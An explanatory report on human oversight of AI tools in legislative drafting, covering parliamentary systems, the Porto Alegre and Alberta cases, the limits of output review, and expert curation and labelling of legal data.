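# Human Oversight of AI in Law-Making: Expert Data Selection and Output Review

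## How laws and regulations are written and where AI assists

Parliaments, drafting offices and government agencies now use AI systems to summarise, check and draft laws. Human oversight is the control that people keep over these systems, and it takes two main forms. In expert data selection, people who know the law choose, check and label the texts a system learns from or consults. In output review, people examine what a system produces. Nearly every institution that adopts such a system says that a person remains in control. How reliable this assurance is depends partly on the system's task and the stage of law-making at which it is used.

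Binding general rules are either statutes or regulations. A legislature passes statutes by vote, and little besides the constitution limits their content. A government agency issues regulations, but only under powers granted by statute. For example, a statute might impose a tax on online casinos and let the tax authority set the filing dates by regulation. Legislatures seldom have to justify their votes, but in many countries an agency must explain why it adopted a rule and how it considered objections, and a court can annul the rule if the explanation is missing or poor. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, who warns that careless use of AI could expose regulations to this kind of challenge.

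### One measure, from instruction to law in force

In the casino tax example, a minister decides that online casinos should pay a share of their revenue. Officials in the finance ministry turn the decision into written instructions that specify who pays, on what amount, from what date, and with what penalty. Legislative counsel, the lawyers who turn policy instructions into the text of bills, then write the clauses. Much of their work is sending questions back to the ministry, because instructions that look complete rarely are. For example, they may ask whether revenue includes bets placed with promotional credit, which someone in the ministry then has to decide.

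Legal checks follow. Government lawyers compare the draft with the constitution, the existing tax acts and the country's treaties, and verify each definition and cross-reference. The ministry publishes the draft for consultation, and casinos, charities, tax advisers and members of the public respond. Officials summarise what came in, and the minister decides what to change. (The order varies, and some governments consult before anyone has drafted a word.)

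The bill then goes to parliament. Araco, Battistoni and colleagues (2025), who work at the Italian Senate, describe its procedure in *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato*. A drafting service revises the bill's form, syntax and references. A committee debates and amends it. The full chamber receives the committee's version alongside the original, amends it again and votes. The text then goes to the other chamber or, if both have agreed, to the president of the republic. Between May 2001 and June 2025, the Senate received 41,120 bills, of which about 5 per cent became law, and voted on about 713,000 amendments.

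After the head of state signs the act and the official gazette prints it, editors consolidate it, working its changes into the older acts it amends so that readers can see the current law. Meanwhile, the tax authority's own officials draft its regulation on filing dates, and its lawyers check the text. In a system such as the American one, the agency then publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers significant objections before it issues the final rule.

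### How a language model produces legal text

Most of the newer tools at these stages use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. In the first phase of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this an enormous number of times lowers the average of −log p(next token | preceding text) across the whole collection. Developers then train the model on sample requests with good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, so that it carries out an instruction instead of merely continuing it. To write a clause, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

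Language models are trained to produce probable continuations of text, which are often true but need not be. They can therefore fabricate, producing output that reads as fact but has no basis. Citations are a particular problem because their form is so regular. "Section 14(2) of the Gambling Tax Act" looks like a real reference whether or not the section exists, and a model without access to outside sources cannot check. The training text also has a cut-off date. It doesn't include later changes to the law, so a section the model reproduces perfectly may no longer be in force.

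*Report on AI in Parliamentary Context* (Palmirani, Bresciani and colleagues, 2024) lists further weaknesses specific to law. "Art. 3" and "art. 13" look almost alike as strings but may be unrelated. Repealed acts can carry as much weight in the training text as acts in force. Systems can also lose conditions and connectors such as "and" and "or", which may determine the meaning of a whole definition. The list covers older machine-learning methods as well as language models, and newer models have very likely reduced some of these weaknesses, especially the loss of connectors. The problem with repealed law is harder to fix, because even a more capable model needs accurate information about which text is valid on which date.

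Fine-tuning is one of two techniques for adapting a general model to legal work. It continues the model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. The French government used it to build LLaMandement, which writes neutral summaries of proposed amendments for the officials who prepare ministers for debate. Fine-tuning is good for teaching a model a format or vocabulary, but it is poorly suited to keeping up with changes in the law because each new act would require more training.

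Retrieval gives the model selected documents at the moment of the request, without changing the model's internal numbers. A search program finds the passages in an index that are closest to the question and adds them to the model's input. The model answers from these passages and can cite them. The European Parliament's Archibot uses retrieval to answer questions from more than 100,000 archive documents. Retrieval tends to reduce fabrication, and it gives a reviewer sources to check the answer against. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns a superseded version of an act, or if the model misreads the right one. In the second case, the reviewer sees a genuine citation beside a claim that the source does not support, which is probably harder to notice than an invented statute.

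### Tools in daily use

Official use of AI in the core of law-making was rare in 2024. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a survey from that year by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of parliaments, with answers from 115 parliaments or chambers. Some 29 per cent used AI, most often to transcribe debates. Only 3 per cent used it to draft bills and manage amendments, though 27 per cent planned to. *L'intelligenza artificiale in Senato* (2025), a short summary from the Italian Senate, attributes to the same survey both the 3 per cent figure and a share of 51 per cent for AI in drafting and amendments; the larger figure presumably covers digital systems of every kind. Bar-Siman-Tov points out that the survey may also understate use, because members and staff may use ChatGPT privately without telling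 anyone.

The Italian Senate's amendment manager, GEM, has run since 2016 and tracks amendments from filing to publication. For each article, the Senate's rules require votes first on amendments that delete the whole article, then on those that replace it, then on partial deletions and replacements, and finally on additions. GEM identifies each amendment's type from its wording and proposes a voting order, which officials check before the file goes to print.

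Since 2021 a companion program, Similis, has grouped amendments with similar wording, because the Senate debates identical amendments together and puts them to a single vote. IPU's *Amendment and legislative text similarity assessment tool* (2024) describes the procedure. A staff member selects a batch of texts, Similis clusters them, and the same person reviews the clusters. Araco and colleagues acknowledge that Similis does well on short amendments that share many words but less well on long or varied ones, so it can put two amendments with the same effect but different wording in separate clusters.

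On 23 September 2015, during GEM's trial period, the Senate received 82,730,460 amendments to a single constitutional reform bill, all generated by an algorithm. GEM put them in order within three days, but the Senate's president declared nearly all of them inadmissible on the ground that nobody could examine so many on the merits.

Classification is the other established use. In Rome, a neural network proposes subject labels for each article of a bill from a thesaurus of more than 3,000 terms, and officials approve them before publication. The Brazilian Chamber of Deputies classifies bills with its Ulysses programme. The US House of Representatives launched its Comparative Print Suite in October 2022. The suite previews consolidation by marking up current law to show how a bill would change it. Palmirani and colleagues put its accuracy at 90 per cent. It displays an alert when it cannot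 carry out an amendment, for example because the drafting is faulty or the database of current law contains a mistake.

British officials have used an in-house tool called Consult on a real consultation, which was part of a review of the water sector. The government says the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours.

Most of these systems sort, label or compare text that people wrote, and do not write law themselves. Several, including GEM's ordering program and Similis, need no large language model and run on an ordinary computer.

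### Pilots, orders and announcements

Generative tools are at an earlier stage. The Senate is trying them inside GEM to correct the style of amendments, apply an amendment to the bill and produce the side-by-side text. It is also testing an analyser for what Italian officials call "mute" amendments, which refer to so many other acts that hardly anyone can tell what they would do. The analyser takes in the amendment, the acts it cites and the acts those cite in turn, and describes the likely effect. Araco and colleagues report that checking the description may take as much work as writing it, and that automatic drafts of summary records of sittings have so far not been satisfactory.

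Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. Taglialatela's *Le assemblee rappresentative nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* describes the Chamber's tools for complex documents, drafting and citizens' questions as pilot projects, and GENAI4LEX-B is best counted among them until its routine use is reported. In 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, ran a proof of concept for using AI to write first drafts of explanatory notes. These notes explain a bill clause by clause, and the trial did not include drafting the bill itself.

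According to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, Virginia's then governor, Glenn Youngkin, required all state agencies in July 2025 to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a company founded that year. The software scans regulations and guidance for passages the state could cut or simplify, and the aim was to reduce regulation by a third. Although the software reviews rules already in force, repealing a regulation normally requires a new rule, which must itself be drafted and justified. The order is evidence of the state's intent, but it gives little indication of how often the software's suggestions are right.

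Writing first drafts of laws is the use of AI that attracts the most attention, but it is also the least documented. In 2023, California congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written, but it was nonbinding and only expressed support for Congress's attention to AI. The US Department of Education is experimenting with AI-assisted drafting of regulations, and the Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use Google's Gemini to draft its own. Monique Priestley, a member of the Vermont House of Representatives, told McQue that she uses language models to research bills and suggest revisions to particular provisions, then has another person check the result. She also said policy staff worry that lobbyists could give AI-written amendments directly to a committee chair, bypassing legislative counsel, so that no lawyer would read them, though she didn't know of any case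 where this had happened.

Bar-Siman-Tov judged in 2025 that language models still draft less well than expert human drafters. That judgment rests on studies of earlier models, so it may soon be out of date. Lists of what AI could do call for even more caution. IPU's *The role of AI in parliaments* lists uses ranging from impact analysis to plain-language summaries, but notes that many are still unexplored or at the prototype stage.

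### Errors that matter in law

A reviewer at any of these stages may look for different kinds of error. Five kinds matter most, and the casino tax illustrates all five.

- **Wrong citation.** The bill refers to a section that does not exist, or to a real one that deals with something else. Software can find the first sort: the Senate's reference-finder, Linkoln, turns citations into links to the acts. The second sort needs a reader who opens the link.
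- **Wrong definition.** "Online casino" turns out to cover the state lottery's website, or "revenue" has one meaning in the bill and another in the tax code it amends.
- **Conflict with existing law.** An older act exempts some of the same companies from the tax. Nothing on the face of the draft gives this away, and the reviewer has to know the rest of the statute book or search it.
- **Wrong legal effect.** Every sentence is in order and the provision still does something its makers did not intend. Estonia had a real case, which Stokel-Walker reports. A flaw in gambling legislation let online casinos avoid tax, at a cost to the state of some €2 million a month, and it was a member of the public with a home-made AI error-finder who flagged it. Nothing in the account suggests that AI had caused the flaw. The prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider checking bills with AI.
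- **A policy choice nobody made.** The instructions were silent on promotional credit. Legislative counsel would have asked the ministry. A language model may fill the gap with whatever earlier tax acts usually provide, a tendency towards past practice that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described to McQue. The resulting clause can be grammatical, correctly cited and perfectly lawful, and a reviewer who checks it for mistakes will find none, although no minister or official ever decided that bets placed with free credit should go untaxed.

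## What human oversight of legislative AI means

If a reviewer approved the clause on promotional credit, the ministry could truthfully report that a person had checked the bill. Whether this counts as oversight depends on what people control, when they review the system's work, and what they can do if they dislike it.

Staff from ten national parliaments and the European Parliament contributed to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024). The guidelines recommend that a parliament start with small pilots, choose uses with clear benefits and manageable risks, and ensure "robust human oversight". In a foreword, the Union's secretary general, Martin Chungong, writes that AI should support human ability and not replace it, particularly in democratic deliberation and decision-making. A parliament that accepts this advice still has to decide what kind of oversight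 each system needs.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before anyone uses it. At the Italian Senate, for example, an official approves the subject labels before publication. The reviewer's workload grows with every output, so the arrangement suits a tool that produces ten drafts a month better than one that produces ten thousand.

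With a human on the loop, a person monitors a running system and can step in, but does not approve each output. For example, staff who run an archive chatbot might read a sample of its answers every week and switch it off if the quality drops. Wrong answers outside the sample reach readers unchecked.

With humans in command, people decide whether, where and on what terms an institution uses an AI system, and they can withdraw it. A parliament that permits AI summaries but forbids AI-drafted clauses is exercising command, even if the people who made that decision never read any of the system's outputs.

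An institution often needs to combine these arrangements, because one doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, a government lawyer who approves every clause of an AI draft is in the loop, but neither the lawyer nor the lawyer's office is in command if the ministry chose the tool, fixed the deadline and won't let them start again from a blank page.

### When people look, and how many

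People can oversee an AI system before they use it, at each output, or after a law is in force. Before use, they choose the task and the legal texts, and test the system on questions whose answers they know. A fault such as an index full of repealed acts would recur in every draft, and it is easiest to fix at this stage. Reviewing each output can catch problems specific to that text. Oversight after adoption reveals effects that nobody foresaw, but by then fixing the law usually takes another statute. The Estonian gambling flaw was discovered at this last stage.

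It also matters whether one reviewer or an institution is responsible for oversight. A single reviewer brings attention and, ideally, knowledge of the subject. An institution can add second readers, a record of what the system wrote and what people changed, and a rule about who may stop the process.

Additional reviewers help most when they read independently. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a certain error 30 per cent of the time. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the later reviewers skim because they trust the one before them, that figure rises towards 30 per cent. A long chain of approvals may therefore give much less protection than one would expect from the number of signatures.

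### Porto Alegre: a vote without knowledge

In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre in southern Brazil, asked ChatGPT to write a bill that would stop the municipal water department from charging property owners to replace stolen meters. His request was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, returned eight articles and a statement of reasons.

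A document on the website of Porto Alegre's city council, the Câmara de Vereadores, shows this text beside the version that the council's drafting section made from it. Rosário's office entered ChatGPT's text in the council's electronic files on 7 June without changing a word. The statement of reasons broke off in mid-sentence because that version of ChatGPT limited the length of its answers. Rosário had not noticed, but the drafting section had, and his office asked ChatGPT for a shorter statement. On 23 June the drafting section reported that it had corrected the spelling and brought the bill into line with good legislative technique.

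The staff changed more than that description suggests. They turned ChatGPT's free-standing law into a new article of a 1987 law. They replaced "property owner" with "user of the service", which presumably extends the protection to tenants. They also cut an article that allowed the water department to issue supplementary rules. They left the statement of reasons unchanged, so it still referred to property owners although the bill no longer did.

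The 36-member council passed the bill unanimously in October, the mayor signed it, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed where the text had come from only after the mayor had signed it. He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Independent, that the bill would never have reached a vote if he had disclosed this earlier.

People acted at every step, and at least one step involved real professional review. Someone in the drafting section read the text closely enough to see that it was unfinished, and knew the city's laws well enough to see where it belonged. There was a human in the loop in the narrow sense, but only Rosário and his office were in command, because nobody else knew there was a decision to make about using AI. The council's president, Hamilton Sossmeier, acknowledged that no law forbade what Rosário had done, but still called it a "dangerous precedent"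 because more complex laws might follow.

Rosário's defence was that councillors often copy a similar law from another city, and that ChatGPT does much the same. This has some force, since legislators vote on many texts without knowing who wrote them. However, a law copied from another city has a source that colleagues can look up and some experience of how it worked there, while ChatGPT's text had neither.

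A careful reader of an AI-drafted bill should also look for rules that nobody requested. Rosário asked only for a ban on the charge. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for replacing the meter, free water if the department missed the deadline, a duty to report the theft at once, and an exception for negligent owners. The drafting section kept all four in its version. The exception weakens the ban Rosário asked for, because it lets the department charge some victims of theft. Rosário has said that the free water wasn't his idea but that he thought it a good one and kept it, so an elected person did consider and choose that suggestion. It is unclear whether he gave the negligence exception the same thought, and his 35 colleagues had every reason to assume that someone had intended each rule in the bill.

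The case shows that the council could review a text and vote on it without controlling the use of AI, but it doesn't show that the law is a bad one. Outsiders often know no more about that use than the council did. Unbias the News' editorial *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper?* argues that the public mostly learns about legislators' use of AI when legislators or parliaments choose to disclose it.

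### Alberta: a disclosed first draft

The Canadian province of Alberta announced in advance how it would use AI to draft the Alberta Whisky Act, which defines what distillers may sell as "Alberta Whisky". Nate Glubish, the province's technology minister, explained the plan in *Using AI to Draft Legislation*, his response to a petition to remove him from office, partly over this project. He wrote that the province's legislative counsel had no time to work on whisky rules and that distillers might have to wait years. An AI system would analyse the whisky rules of Scotland, Ireland, the United States and Canada and draft initial language. Legislative counsel would then review "every single clause", and lawyers from the justice ministry would look for errors, omissions and unintended consequences. The draft would then go to the governing party's members, the cabinet and finally the legislature.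 Glubish thought this process could shorten the development of legislation by up to 80 per cent.

He wrote before a draft existed, so his post is evidence of what the government intended, not of what reviewers did. When the government introduced the bill on 31 March 2026, the responsible minister, Dale Nally, said that AI had supplied the "building blocks" and that "human eyes" had also contributed to the final text (Global News, *Alberta government tables legislation to designate official Alberta whisky label*, 2026). The law firm Fasken states in an article on Mondaq that officials and legislative counsel kept responsibility for review, revision and every level of approval. Neither the ministers nor the firm says how many clauses counsel rewrote or how many errors they found.

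Alberta's legislators said little about the use of AI to draft the bill. The second reading on 2 April lasted less than an hour, and no speaker mentioned AI, according to the Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Alberta Hansard* (2026). At third reading two weeks later, Brooks Arcand-Paul, an opposition member, said the bill was perhaps so sensible because "it was drafted by AI", without the emotion he found in other government bills. He asked how much water the AI had used. No one in either debate asked what the reviewers had corrected. The act took effect on 21 May, according to Fasken's *Distilled Law, Part 1* (2026).

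Alberta's government was in control in a way that Porto Alegre's council was not. It chose the project, said so publicly and could have dropped it. People also clearly made at least one of the act's central choices, which is that a whisky must contain at least two-thirds Alberta-grown grain to carry the label. Nally told the assembly on 16 April that the government had settled on this share with distillers and grain growers because the larger distillers might not be able to meet a 100 per cent rule after a bad harvest (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2026). This gives critics a reason they can dispute, whereas nobody has offered a reason for Porto Alegre's 30 days.

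Still, the quality of the review in Alberta must be taken largely on trust. Disclosure gave members the chance to examine how the government had used AI, but they hardly did so in these debates.

### The argument in seven premises

Glubish's defence is a clear version of an argument most institutions make, that an AI system may get things wrong but the result is safe because people check the text before it becomes law.

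A fair standard for "safe" AI-assisted drafting has two parts. The laws should contain no more residual errors, meaning errors still in the text after review, than laws people write unaided, and no worse ones. And people with the authority to make the policy choices should actually have made them. Glubish quotes Randy Goebel, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, who points out that people have been drafting laws wrongly for centuries. Nobody demands perfection from unaided drafting, so it would be unreasonable to demand it from AI-assisted drafting.

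To reach that conclusion from the fact that a person checks the text, the argument needs seven premises.

1. **The legal data the system uses are sound.** If a drafting tool consults an outdated copy of the tax code, it can repeat the same mistake in draft after draft. A reviewer who verifies the draft against the same copy will find that everything agrees.

2. **Reviewers can find the errors by checking the draft.** Anyone who read to the end of ChatGPT's statement of reasons could see that it was unfinished. But the draft contained no sign that a law from 1987 was the proper place for the new rule, and the drafting section had to know that already. If an error leaves no trace in the text, even a perfect reading of the text will miss it.

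3. **People check enough outputs, often enough.** This is easy to satisfy for a single bill, which counsel can read in full. It is much harder for Consult, the British tool for consultation responses, where careful reading of every result would cancel the saving. Systems also change when suppliers update them, so a good result in January is weak evidence about July.

4. **Reviewers notice errors and do not defer to the machine.** An error that a reader could find is harmless only if the actual reader finds it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, would leave the error in place even though a person had approved the text.

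5. **Reviewers have the time and the skill.** Alberta turned to AI because its legislative counsel were overloaded, and its plan then relied on the same office to review every clause. If a good review takes nearly as long as drafting, the office must either give up most of the promised saving or review less thoroughly.

6. **Approving a text supplies the judgement that law-making requires.** Counsel who draft the casino tax themselves run into the question of promotional credit, while counsel who receive a finished clause may not. If the value of drafting lies partly in such questions, a review that removes every error may still leave choices that nobody made.

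7. **Someone is answerable, knows that AI was used, and can refuse.** Porto Alegre's councillors were answerable to voters for the law, but they could not weigh or refuse a use of AI that they didn't know about. Legal duties of oversight and disclosure exist largely to secure this premise.

Each premise addresses a failure that the others do not. Sound data do not help a reviewer who has only ten minutes, and even a skilled reviewer with enough time cannot object to the use of a tool if a colleague has concealed it.

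A chain of seven premises is also weaker than it looks. If each premise independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding in a given institution, all seven would hold in only about 48 per cent of cases (0.9⁷). That calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, an office with enough experienced lawyers is more likely to notice errors and to feel able to refuse a bad draft. Most of the premises can also hold partly. Slightly outdated data will usually give reviewers a few more errors to catch and only occasionally cause a disaster.

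An institution can also violate a premise and still produce a good law, as Porto Alegre may have done. The law is then good for some other reason, such as a simple subject or an alert drafting section, so the institution can't cite its human check as proof that its next law will be good.

### Matching oversight to risk

Applying the strictest oversight to every task would be expensive and probably counterproductive, because reviewers would spend their attention on trivial outputs. *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* recommends a risk-based approach. For legislative work, the main considerations are how much harm a missed error would do, how easily a reader could notice it, how quickly someone could undo it, and how many outputs need checking. One way to apply them is as follows.

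| Task | Likely result of a missed error | Oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling bills by subject | A search misses a document until staff correct the label | On the loop, with regular samples |
| Grouping amendments for a vote | Members vote once on texts that differ in effect | In the loop, with an official confirming each group before the vote |
| Sorting consultation responses | A minister decides without seeing a serious objection | On the loop, with samples compared to the originals and full reading of long or technical responses |
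| Drafting explanatory notes | Readers misunderstand what a clause does | In the loop, with the clause's own drafter checking the note |
| Drafting clauses for a narrow or voluntary scheme | A limited group faces a faulty rule until the legislature amends it | In command and in the loop, with a disclosed decision to use AI and review of every clause |
| Drafting clauses on crime, tax, health or benefits | Many people lose liberty, money or care | In command first, with the option of no AI drafting; otherwise officials settle the policy choices beforehand and a second lawyer reviews independently |

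The Whisky Act belongs in the second-to-last row, mainly because its scheme is voluntary. A distiller who finds the definition faulty can go on selling Canadian whisky as before, which limits the harm from a drafting error while the legislature repairs it. Nally, the Act's minister, chose whisky because the subject "doesn't involve any hearts or lungs". That is a reasonable first test, but a law can do a lot of damage without endangering anyone's life, as the Estonian gambling flaw did.

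The guidelines advise a low-risk pilot of this kind, but its lessons do not necessarily apply to other laws. Foreign whisky laws gave the system close models to follow, and the finished act is short enough for counsel to review every clause. A benefits act would offer neither advantage. A detailed record of what the system wrote, what the reviewers changed and why could still be useful for other laws. Porto Alegre has at least put the two versions of its text side by side for anyone to compare, although the sponsor hid the use of AI until the bill was law. The Alberta ministers' accounts include no such comparison.

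## Expert selection and labelling of legal data

Alberta's government decided in advance which countries' whisky rules its AI system would analyse, and that choice probably influenced the draft before anyone reviewed it. This is a small example of data selection, the form of oversight meant to ensure that the legal data a system uses are sound. There is reasonable evidence that expert work on data helps with narrow tasks, such as finding references or similar bills, but much less evidence that it helps with drafting laws.

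### What a parliament can and cannot choose

A parliament can choose the documents a retrieval tool searches, the examples engineers use to fine-tune a model, and the test questions used to judge whether the tool is good enough, but it can't choose the original training data of a commercial model. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, point out that a politician who takes advice from such a model cannot even inspect that data.

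The original training still matters when the retrieved documents are perfect, because the model may fill any gap in them with whatever earlier laws usually provide. A parliament that dislikes the result can change supplier or, in principle, train its own model. The US Congressional Research Service would like to train one on legislative data, but few parliaments could afford to build a large model from scratch. (The EU AI Act's data rules, where they apply, fall mainly on the developer.)

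Mistakes in the three kinds of data that a parliament controls have different consequences. Staff can replace a wrong document in a retrieval index within minutes, and the next answer can draw on the new one. A wrong fine-tuning example changes the model itself, and engineers normally have to retrain it to remove the example's influence. A wrong answer in a test set may be the worst mistake, because it misleads the people who decide whether to use the system.

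### Building the collection

The work starts with a specific definition of the task, such as "Find every provision in force on 1 January 2027 that defines gambling revenue or exempts a gambling company from tax." A lawyer can judge whether an answer to this is complete, whereas "Help with the casino tax" is too vague for anyone to know which texts to collect.

Experts then gather authoritative texts: acts, the regulations under them, treaties and leading court rulings. Palmirani and colleagues argue that a legal dataset should include the provisions that each text cites, since definitions, exceptions and penalties are often in another act. They also advise parliaments to build on existing work. Official journals began to publish legislation online in the 1990s, and EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, has consolidated EU legislation since 1999. Many institutions now store their texts in Akoma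 Ntoso, a common format that marks the structure of a legal document so that software can process it.

Each version of a provision also needs a start date *s* and an end date *e*, and it applies on date *t* when *s* ≤ *t* < *e*. For the casino tax, *t* is the day the tax begins, which may be a year after the drafting, so the collection must include changes that parliament has passed but that have not yet taken effect. A clause about offences committed in 2024 may need the 2024 version instead. Palmirani and colleagues deal with repealed acts by giving them less weight in a model's calculations, but for retrieval a strict date filter is simpler and probably safer.

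Repealed and foreign law should stay out of ordinary search results but remain in the collection. Counsel need repealed acts to write transitional rules, and Alberta used foreign acts deliberately. Mixing these with current domestic law without labels is dangerous. For example, several Commonwealth countries have a Companies Act, and a search that compares only words may return the wrong country's act.

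Finally, someone must record each text's official source, version and collection date, and who checked it. If a faulty definition turns up in a draft, staff can use this record to correct the source and look for other drafts that relied on it.

The *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* recommend that every piece of data have a data owner, who decides how to store, describe and protect it and who may use it. The owner is responsible for the data's accuracy from creation to disposal and appoints one or more data stewards. The stewards manage data quality from day to day, train staff, and help users who find an error or don't understand an entry. The chief information officer acts as data custodian and runs the infrastructure, including backups. Users have a duty to report problems.

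These roles are useful because otherwise correcting a wrong text in a database tends to be nobody's job. But they come from general data management, and legal data needs more. The sample database entry in the guidelines has fields for a bill's title, issue date, owner, steward and main source, but none for the dates between which a provision was in force. A parliament would have to add those fields. It would also need a lawyer, or an editor of the official consolidated text, to decide hard cases, such as whether a later act has repealed an earlier one by implication.

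### What agreement between experts can show

Some systems need labels as well as texts. Lawyers might mark which provisions impose a duty, or which phrases refer to another law, so that engineers can use these labels to train or test the software. At least two people should independently label some of the same items. If they often disagree, one person's labels are unreliable for training or testing.

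Raw agreement exaggerates how well they did, because some of it is luck. Suppose two lawyers read 200 provisions and decide whether each imposes a duty on casinos. They agree on 170 of them, or 85 per cent. Each lawyer answered yes to half the provisions. If they had answered at random in those proportions, both would have said yes 25 per cent of the time and no 25 per cent of the time, so chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the lawyers covered:

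κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.7

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.7 is substantial agreement, but it still leaves 30 provisions on which two lawyers gave opposite answers.

The same 85 per cent agreement can be much weaker evidence of reliable labelling when one answer is rare. If each lawyer had found a duty in only 20 of the 200 provisions, chance agreement would be 82 per cent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) and kappa would fall to about 0.17. Of the 35 provisions marked by at least one lawyer, only five would have been marked by both. Many of the things that matter most in law, such as an exemption hidden in an unrelated act, are similarly rare.

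When lawyers label a provision differently, it helps to find out why before choosing one label. Some disagreements are mistakes that a second reading resolves. Others come from the instructions. If these don't say whether a conditional duty counts as a duty, lawyers will keep disagreeing about conditional clauses until someone clarifies it. But sometimes the provision supports two readings, and keeping only the majority label would train the system to treat an ambiguous provision as clear. It would be better to keep both labels and tell legislative counsel that the provision may need redrafting.

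Researchers who label mentions in running text often report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, instead of kappa. Precision is the share of marked mentions that are correct, and recall is the share of true mentions that someone marked. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent give an F1 of about 82 per cent. To compare two people, researchers treat one person's marks as the answer key and score the other's against it.

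*The GELATO Dataset for Legislative NER* (2026) reports such a comparison for 131 bills from the US Congress. The task was named-entity recognition (NER), which means finding and classifying mentions of things such as laws, people and organisations. Three annotators labelled about 80 bills each, with enough overlap to compare every pair. Their agreement ranged from 62.5 to 80.1 per cent, depending on the pair and the level of detail. The paper describes this as high, which seems generous for the lowest pair. The disagreement suggests that even a task as basic as marking what a bill mentions takes considerable judgement.

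### Testing on unseen law and keeping up with changes

Before anyone trains or adjusts a system, experts should set some examples aside and use them only for testing. Otherwise a good score may only show that the system was trained on the answers. This separation matters more in law than in most fields because legal texts repeat one another heavily. A test is too easy if it includes a clause nearly identical to one in the training set.

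The GELATO project separated its training and test data well. All 80 training bills came from the House of Representatives and all 30 test bills came from the Senate, so the test shows whether the software works on another chamber's bills. However, the researchers chose Senate bills of between 3,000 and 9,000 characters, so the result may not apply to longer ones.

A test for a drafting tool should include some trick questions. One kind is about a rule that parliament has recently changed, where the model's original training favours the old answer and the retrieved act gives the new one. Another is about something that no law covers, where the right response is that there is no source. Correct answers about settled, well-known law alone don't show that the curated collection improves the tool's answers.

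When the law changes, the stewards have to revise the texts, the labels and the test answers together. Otherwise, last year's answer key would mark a correct statement of the new tax rate as an error. After each revision, staff can rerun the whole test to see whether the changes caused errors elsewhere.

### Brazil's Ulysses programme

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and the researchers who work with it have published unusually detailed accounts of this kind of work. In the Ulysses programme, annotators have labelled bills and laws, and the Chamber's experts have judged search results.

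The original labelled collection, from 2022, contained 150 bills and 800 requests from members for legislative advice. *UlyssesLegalNER-Br* (Albuquerque, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that three groups labelled it in three phases. According to *CDJUR-BR* (2023), a paper on a similar collection of court documents, the first phase trained the annotators, and the organisers measured agreement in the other two with Cohen's kappa, which averaged about 0.9, a very high score.

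Even so, many labels were missing. For the 2026 version, an expert reviewed and corrected 149 of the bills. The number of labelled mentions rose from 3,720 to 4,854, an increase of 30.5 per cent. When mentions are counted by broad category, the expert added 1,249 and removed 85. Some additions may belong to categories that the 2026 team introduced, such as sums of money, so not all of them were necessarily oversights in 2022. Still, the case shows that agreement between annotators is a limited measure of quality, because two annotators who both overlook a reference are counted as agreeing.

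The 2026 collection has 560 documents: 300 bills, 160 rulings and 100 laws. For the laws, the team used only compiled versions of current legislation, which is the right choice for a tool meant for the law in force. Money was short, so software suggested labels and a single expert accepted or corrected them. This is cheaper than labelling from scratch, but it exposes the expert to automation bias. With only one expert, the team could not measure agreement between annotators, so it used scripts to find inconsistent labels and did further manual review.

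The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from about 81 per cent in 2022 to 96.18 per cent in 2026. Better labels may well have contributed, but the figures aren't comparable because the later team used a stronger model and a larger, more varied collection. Both teams also split their material by sentence, so sentences from one law could appear in both training and test sets, and the score on a new law could be lower. On the weakest labels, F1 was between 71 and 82 per cent. If precision and recall were both 96 per cent, the software would still miss about two references in a bill with 50 and mark about two falsely.

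*A classification approach for estimating subjects of bills in the Brazilian Chamber* reports an F1 of 78.94 per cent for software that assigns subjects to bills from their official summaries. The score falls to 72.78 per cent when every subject counts equally, so the software evidently did worse on the less common subjects, where it had fewer examples to learn from.

Legislative consultants at Brazil's Chamber of Deputies give feedback through the tool they use to search for bills. When a member requests a new bill, the consultants first look for similar ones. Until 2021, they chose keywords and read everything the search returned. The current system scores the Chamber's more than 144,000 bills by the words they share with the request, giving more weight to rare words. The Chamber's *Retrieval of relevant documents for the lawmaking expert handling an MP's demand* (2024) describes how the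 consultant sees at least 12 documents, judges each one, and can add relevant documents that the system missed. The option to add documents is important because consultants who only judged the results shown couldn't correct an omission. The Chamber also lists getting consultants to give any feedback as a challenge.

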